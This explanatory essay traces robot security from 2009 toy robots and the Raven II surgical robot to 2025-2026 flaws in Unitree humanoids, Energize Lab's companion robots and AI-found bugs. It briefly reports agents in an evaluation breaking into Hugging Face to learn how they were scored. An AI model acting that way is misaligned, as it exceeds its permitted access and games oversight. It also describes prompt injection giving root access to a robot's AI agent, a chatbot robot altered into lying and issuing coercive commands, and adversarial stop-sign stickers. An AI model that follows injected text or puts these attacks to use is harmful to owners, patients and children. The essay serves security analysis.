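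### How the emergency stop became a weakness

The Raven II had a software emergency stop, or E-stop. If a command would have moved an arm too fast or into a forbidden area, the software halted the whole robot to protect the patient, the people nearby and the machine.

The researchers sent a packet with a high sequence number and an excessive movement, and the robot stopped. By sending such packets repeatedly, they could keep anyone from resetting it properly, which would have made surgery impossible.

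Engineers designed the E-stop to handle accidents. If a slip of the hand produces a dangerous command, stopping is usually the right response, and the operator can reset the robot and continue. An attacker who wants to stop the robot can send the same command deliberately, as often as she likes. The software checked how far and how fast a command would move the arm but not who had sent it, so a stranger could end the operation. Stopping the robot may also endanger the patient, since any extra time in surgery can affect the outcome.

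Removing the E-stop would bring back the accidents it prevents. A better solution is to check each packet's source first, so that a stranger's command never reaches the speed and position test. Bonaci and colleagues recommended authenticating all packets as the minimum for any teleoperated robot on a public network.

Household robots could have the same problem. In their 2009 talk, Denning and colleagues also discussed future robots that would lift elderly people. If one of these robots stopped halfway through a lift, it could leave the person suspended or make them fall. The Rovio could stop almost anywhere without hurting anyone.

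### The cost of protection

To measure how much computing power and memory encryption would need, the team passed the traffic between console and robot through another computer with an ordinary 2.5-gigahertz processor. Encrypting the traffic with AES, a standard method, did not noticeably increase the processor's workload. Encryption used about 3,000 kilobytes more memory on average, and longer keys made no significant difference. The researchers acknowledged that the results might differ if the console and the robot did the encryption themselves.

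Operators of surgical robots also have an advantage over the owner of a Spykee because trained staff are likely to be present at both ends. The staff can agree on a secret by telephone and use it to confirm that the console and the robot are communicating directly with each other. This would prevent the kind of man-in-the-middle attack that worked on the toy.

Video was harder to protect. Bonaci and colleagues expected encryption and authentication to slow the stream too much for surgery, but without them, images of the patient could be exposed. They also proposed limiting how fast the robot carries out commands, so that a sudden burst could not make it jerk, and monitoring the network for a second stream of commands. Monitoring matters because cryptography cannot stop an attacker from flooding the connection. Flooding delays and drops packets, and delays of a fraction of a second lengthened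 the block-moving task from less than a minute to several minutes.

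## Robot flaws and AI-controlled robots in 2025 and 2026

In 2009, an intruder who wanted to spy through a Rovio had to find one house at a time. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reached thousands of home robots at once through the manufacturers' servers, and took over a walking humanoid robot over Bluetooth. By then, AI models also controlled some robots, and an attacker could mislead those models.

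### The Unitree G1

The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, costs about $20,000 and weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) describes it as increasingly common in research labs and universities. It is too expensive to count as a household robot in the 2009 sense, but it is heavy enough to injure someone by walking into them.

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in how Unitree's robots join a Wi-Fi network. The owner sends the network's details to the robot by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, classes the problem as command injection, meaning the robot could run text as a command. A nearby attacker could gain root access, or full control of the robot's computer. The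 flaw affected the G1, another humanoid and two four-legged robots, because all four shared the same firmware, or built-in software. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers said an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without anyone's help.

In August 2026, after about three months of work, Olivier Laflamme published another way to gain root access to a G1 from Bluetooth range. It relied on several weaknesses. The robot accepted some Bluetooth messages without authentication. Unitree's cloud service would unlock a robot's secret key for anyone with a free account, whether or not they owned the robot. The robot's Bluetooth software also had a buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that Denning and colleagues had not looked for in 2009 but thought likely to exist.

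The key resembles the Spykee's key exchange. In both cases the encryption worked, but the designers left out a check on who was at the other end of the connection.

Laflamme also found a way to break into the robot from its local network, which INCIBE records separately as *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the Bluetooth flaw as affecting the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2. Laflamme warned that an intruder could spy through the robot, tamper with its AI models or switch off its collision detection.

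He also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another. He tested this with only two robots in the same room, so the test does not show how far the attack would spread through a warehouse, where distance or differences in software might stop it. The second G1 is only the next victim, so this is not a multi-robot attack like the one with the keys. A walking robot could carry a short-range attack to places that the attacker cannot reach.

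Unitree had fixed part of the problem by the time Laflamme published. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service between 1 July and 6 August and paid him $5,000, and he called the cooperation close to ideal. WowWee, by contrast, had sent Dowling an automated reply. Unitree's new check should stop strangers from obtaining a robot's key the way Laflamme did. The flaws in the robot itself take longer to fix, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that it could not confirm any firmware release that fixed them.

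According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an outsider could alter a Unitree firmware update and the robot would still accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every model Unitree sold as of 26 February 2026.

### Energize Lab's companion robots

Energize Lab makes the Eiliko, a small companion robot that converses using a large language model. In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of the robot's security, which TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from 68,000 robots, apparently all those in use.

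The company's service had also used the conversations to build profiles of the speakers, including their names, ages, relationships and personality traits. More than 31,000 profiles were of children. One profile described a 52-year-old woman who had trouble trusting her family and felt isolated. Someone watching through a Rovio would have needed many hours to learn as much about her. A swindler could use such a profile to choose victims. Azdoufal could also search the conversations by keyword, and when he searched for "suicide", he found people asking the robot about death.

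To test the claim, a reporter for The Verge, whom LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) names as Sean Hollister, bought a new Eiliko robot in August and talked to it for ten minutes. When he asked whether it passed on what it heard, the robot answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

Azdoufal then changed the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. The Eiliko called the reporter Martha, said that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted that the Earth was flat. Some safeguards still worked, and it advised against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

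The Eiliko test shows that a stranger can now remotely carry out something like the psychological attacks that Denning and colleagues had called speculative, with the robot improvising the conversation. The listener was an adult who knew about the test, so it does not show how a child would react. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change every robot in the fleet at once, but The Verge's demonstration involved only one. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings.

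Azdoufal had found a similar problem some months earlier. According to Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026), he wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a video game controller and used an AI tool to work out how. He unintentionally got access to live video from about 7,000 homes. Fortune (2026) adds that he could also turn on microphones and put together floor plans. DJI has reportedly fixed the fault.

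In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office, senators told another maker, the toy company Miko, that their staff had tested a Miko 3 robot and found what appeared to be all of its audio replies open to the public. Anyone could download the robot's side of thousands of conversations with children.

Retailers have also put pressure on such products. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that Amazon removed several children's AI chatbot toys, including Miko's, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Energize Lab is not among the brands she lists. Amazon says it must approve brands before they sell AI toys and that they must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. This somewhat resembles the independent grading that Denning and colleagues proposed, except that Amazon makes the decision and parents see no grade. Fairplay has asked Amazon to make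 the process transparent.

### How much skill an attacker needs

Azdoufal is a software engineer, so his experience with the vacuum cleaner does not show what a complete beginner could do. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that anyone with access to the latest AI tools can now find and exploit flaws that used to require months of specialist research. They gave an AI tool called CAI a consumer robot's name and access to the robot, but no technical documents, and had it look for flaws under human supervision.

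| Robot | Flaws reported | Most serious effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawn mower | 9 | Root access to the robot; access to 267 connected mowers through the maker's server |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton, worn to assist walking | 12 | Motor commands accepted from strangers by Bluetooth; access to a mailbox with an estimated 3,300 support emails |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Movement commands accepted from strangers by Bluetooth; possible loss of suction while on a window |

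The researchers did not confirm all 38 flaws with a working attack. They found two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading the code.

CAI took about seven hours in total, against an estimated 33 for human experts. The researchers equate the human effort with about a working week for a team of specialists, or weeks of work if each person's time is added up, which seems inconsistent with "months". They also report that a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. The researchers acknowledge that their timings are not controlled measurements.

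The study also did not test beginners. The people who guided CAI worked in robot security and may have steered it in ways a novice could not. IOActive (2026), a security company that employs one of the co-authors, nevertheless concluded that the barrier of specialist knowledge "no longer exists". The results support the more modest conclusion that AI saves specialists a lot of time and probably lets people with general computer skills attack robots they know little about. Azdoufal's accident with the vacuum cleaner supports the same conclusion.

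The researchers had a commercial interest in the stronger claim. Seven of the eight worked for or with Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and sells the Robot Immune System, a defensive product that the paper presents as a foundation for future protection. A European grant for developing that product paid for part of the research. Laflamme was one of the company's outside collaborators on the study. The commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the comparison with human experts, but it matters less for the flaws, most of which the team confirmed by testing.

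Many of the flaws were basic. The server for Hookii's mowers still had its default administrator login, and the Spykee's password had also been "admin". The 2009 attacks on the toys were simple too, so a moderately skilled attacker could break into poorly protected robots long before AI tools existed. AI makes a bigger difference to how many robots one person can examine.

The advice to secure the home network is also less useful for the mower, because it has its own mobile data connection that the household's Wi-Fi settings do not affect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no documented way for the owner to turn that connection off. The mower sent its location to the company unencrypted every 30 seconds.

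Finding flaws faster helps owners only if makers fix them. The researchers tried to report their findings to all three companies. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

### Misleading a robot's model

The attacks described so far all depended on getting into a robot or its maker's servers. A robot controlled by an AI model can also go wrong because of what it sees or hears. An attacker might mislead it by putting a sign in front of its camera, without learning its password or changing its software.

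Kohno had worked on this problem with road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, including Kohno, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. To a person it looked like a vandalised stop sign, but an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, labelled it a speed limit sign in every picture from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and knew its internal workings, which made the stickers easier to design. They did not test a self-driving car, which might also have used maps or other sensors to recognise the junction.

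Authentication does not help here because the sign is not a message with a sender to verify. The attack is closer to the false feedback given to the surgeon in the Raven II study. In a robot that runs itself, the model replaces the surgeon, and the attacker can falsify the scene without accessing the network.

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov, Kohno and colleagues asked whether laws against breaking into computers cover someone who fools a model. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mainly covers unauthorised access, and a person who puts a sticker on a sign has not obviously accessed anything. If courts read the law narrowly, some dangerous acts may fall outside it and companies may have less reason to make their models hard to fool, but a broad reading may discourage researchers from testing models for weaknesses. The question is harder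 for a household robot than for a car, since a guest may say something misleading to it by accident.

More recent work on Unitree's robots shows that attackers can break into a robot by tricking its AI model. In a 2025 talk listed by the German hacker association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described using prompt injection, which means giving a language model text that it wrongly treats as an instruction, on the AI agent that runs on the robots. This gave them root access, and with it control of the whole machine. Stickers on a sign can only make a model misjudge what it sees, but this agent could affect the robot's computer. Designers can reduce that danger by limiting what the model can do, even if nobody can make it impossible to fool. The same team also used a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the Internet, without misleading a model.

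### "Evil people" and "evil robots" reconsidered

In 2009 Kohno judged that people misusing robots were a more immediate danger than robots turning on people. The robot cases of 2025 and 2026 fit that judgement, since a person was behind every takeover and no robot turned on its owner by itself. Those people were researchers and a hobbyist, so the cases show only what an "evil" person could do. Interest in attacking robots has grown since 2009, and CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* page now advertises a "Robotic Hacking Village" for people who want to try attacking robots.

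The contrast leaves out harm caused without malice. Azdoufal gained access to thousands of other homes when he only wanted to drive his own vacuum cleaner. He reported the fault, but the families had already been exposed.

It also leaves out AI systems that cause damage nobody intended while pursuing a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described such a case, which involved no robots, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators scored them.

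Kohno's 2009 judgement concerned the near term, so a case from 2026 does not disprove it. But designers today cannot assume that every attack begins with a malicious person. An AI agent might break into a robot to complete an unrelated task, and the robot would need the same authentication to keep it out.

### What the 14 questions miss

The five questions about harm still work well. A designer who asked them would have found that an attacker could use an Eiliko to harm someone's privacy and psychological well-being. The nine questions about the robot and its setting have more gaps, because Denning and colleagues wrote them with one robot in one home in mind.

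The questions only partly cover a maker's cloud service. The question about communication asks which other devices might control the robot, and the team knew from the Spykee that an owner could connect to a robot through a company's website. But none of the questions asks what happens if a stranger gains control of the server. Weaknesses in Energize Lab's systems exposed tens of thousands of households, whereas a Rovio owner's mistake exposed only one. Energize Lab's customers could not have prevented this by choosing better passwords.

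A robot's maker might employ people to steer a customer's robot remotely through chores that its software cannot manage. The question about users concerns inexperience and slow reactions, and the one about other people concerns those in the home, so neither covers these experienced, distant operators. Because they have valid credentials, authentication will not keep out an operator who wants to spy. The household needs to know when someone is watching and be able to refuse.

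The largest gap in the questions concerns the learned model. The sensor question covers private information a robot might collect, but not false information that might reach it. The development question mentions unchecked parts from other companies, and a designer could count a bought-in model as one. Even so, the question would not lead the designer to ask who can put words or pictures in front of the robot, or what the robot might do in response.

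### Influence and resemblance

Some of the recent flaws look very much like those of 2009.

| Kind of flaw | 2009 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private material open to anyone | The Rovio's video stream | Children's photographs and audio recordings held by Energize Lab |
| No check on who sends a command | The RoboSapien's infrared control | The HOBOT window cleaner and the Hypershell exoskeleton |
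| Default login still in use | The Rovio's account without a password | The server for Hookii's mowers |
| Private data sent unencrypted | The Rovio's video and password | The Hookii mower's location |
| Poorly protected updates | The Rovio's update page, which Dowling suspected but did not test | Unitree's firmware and the HOBOT window cleaner |

The resemblance does not mean that the 2009 paper led to these discoveries. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite 32 works, including earlier research on robot vacuum cleaners and humanoids, but not the 2009 paper or anything else by Kohno. Paganini's account of Laflamme's research does not mention the paper either. Kohno's later work on the Raven II and the stop signs continues some of the paper's concerns, but this does not show that it influenced robot makers or other researchers.

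Denning and colleagues predicted that more capable robots would reach homes with similar flaws unless designers acted early. Researchers who were apparently not following their paper have since found such flaws in products from several companies. The lack of citations does not weaken the prediction, because these findings are better evidence for it than if the researchers had set out to confirm it.
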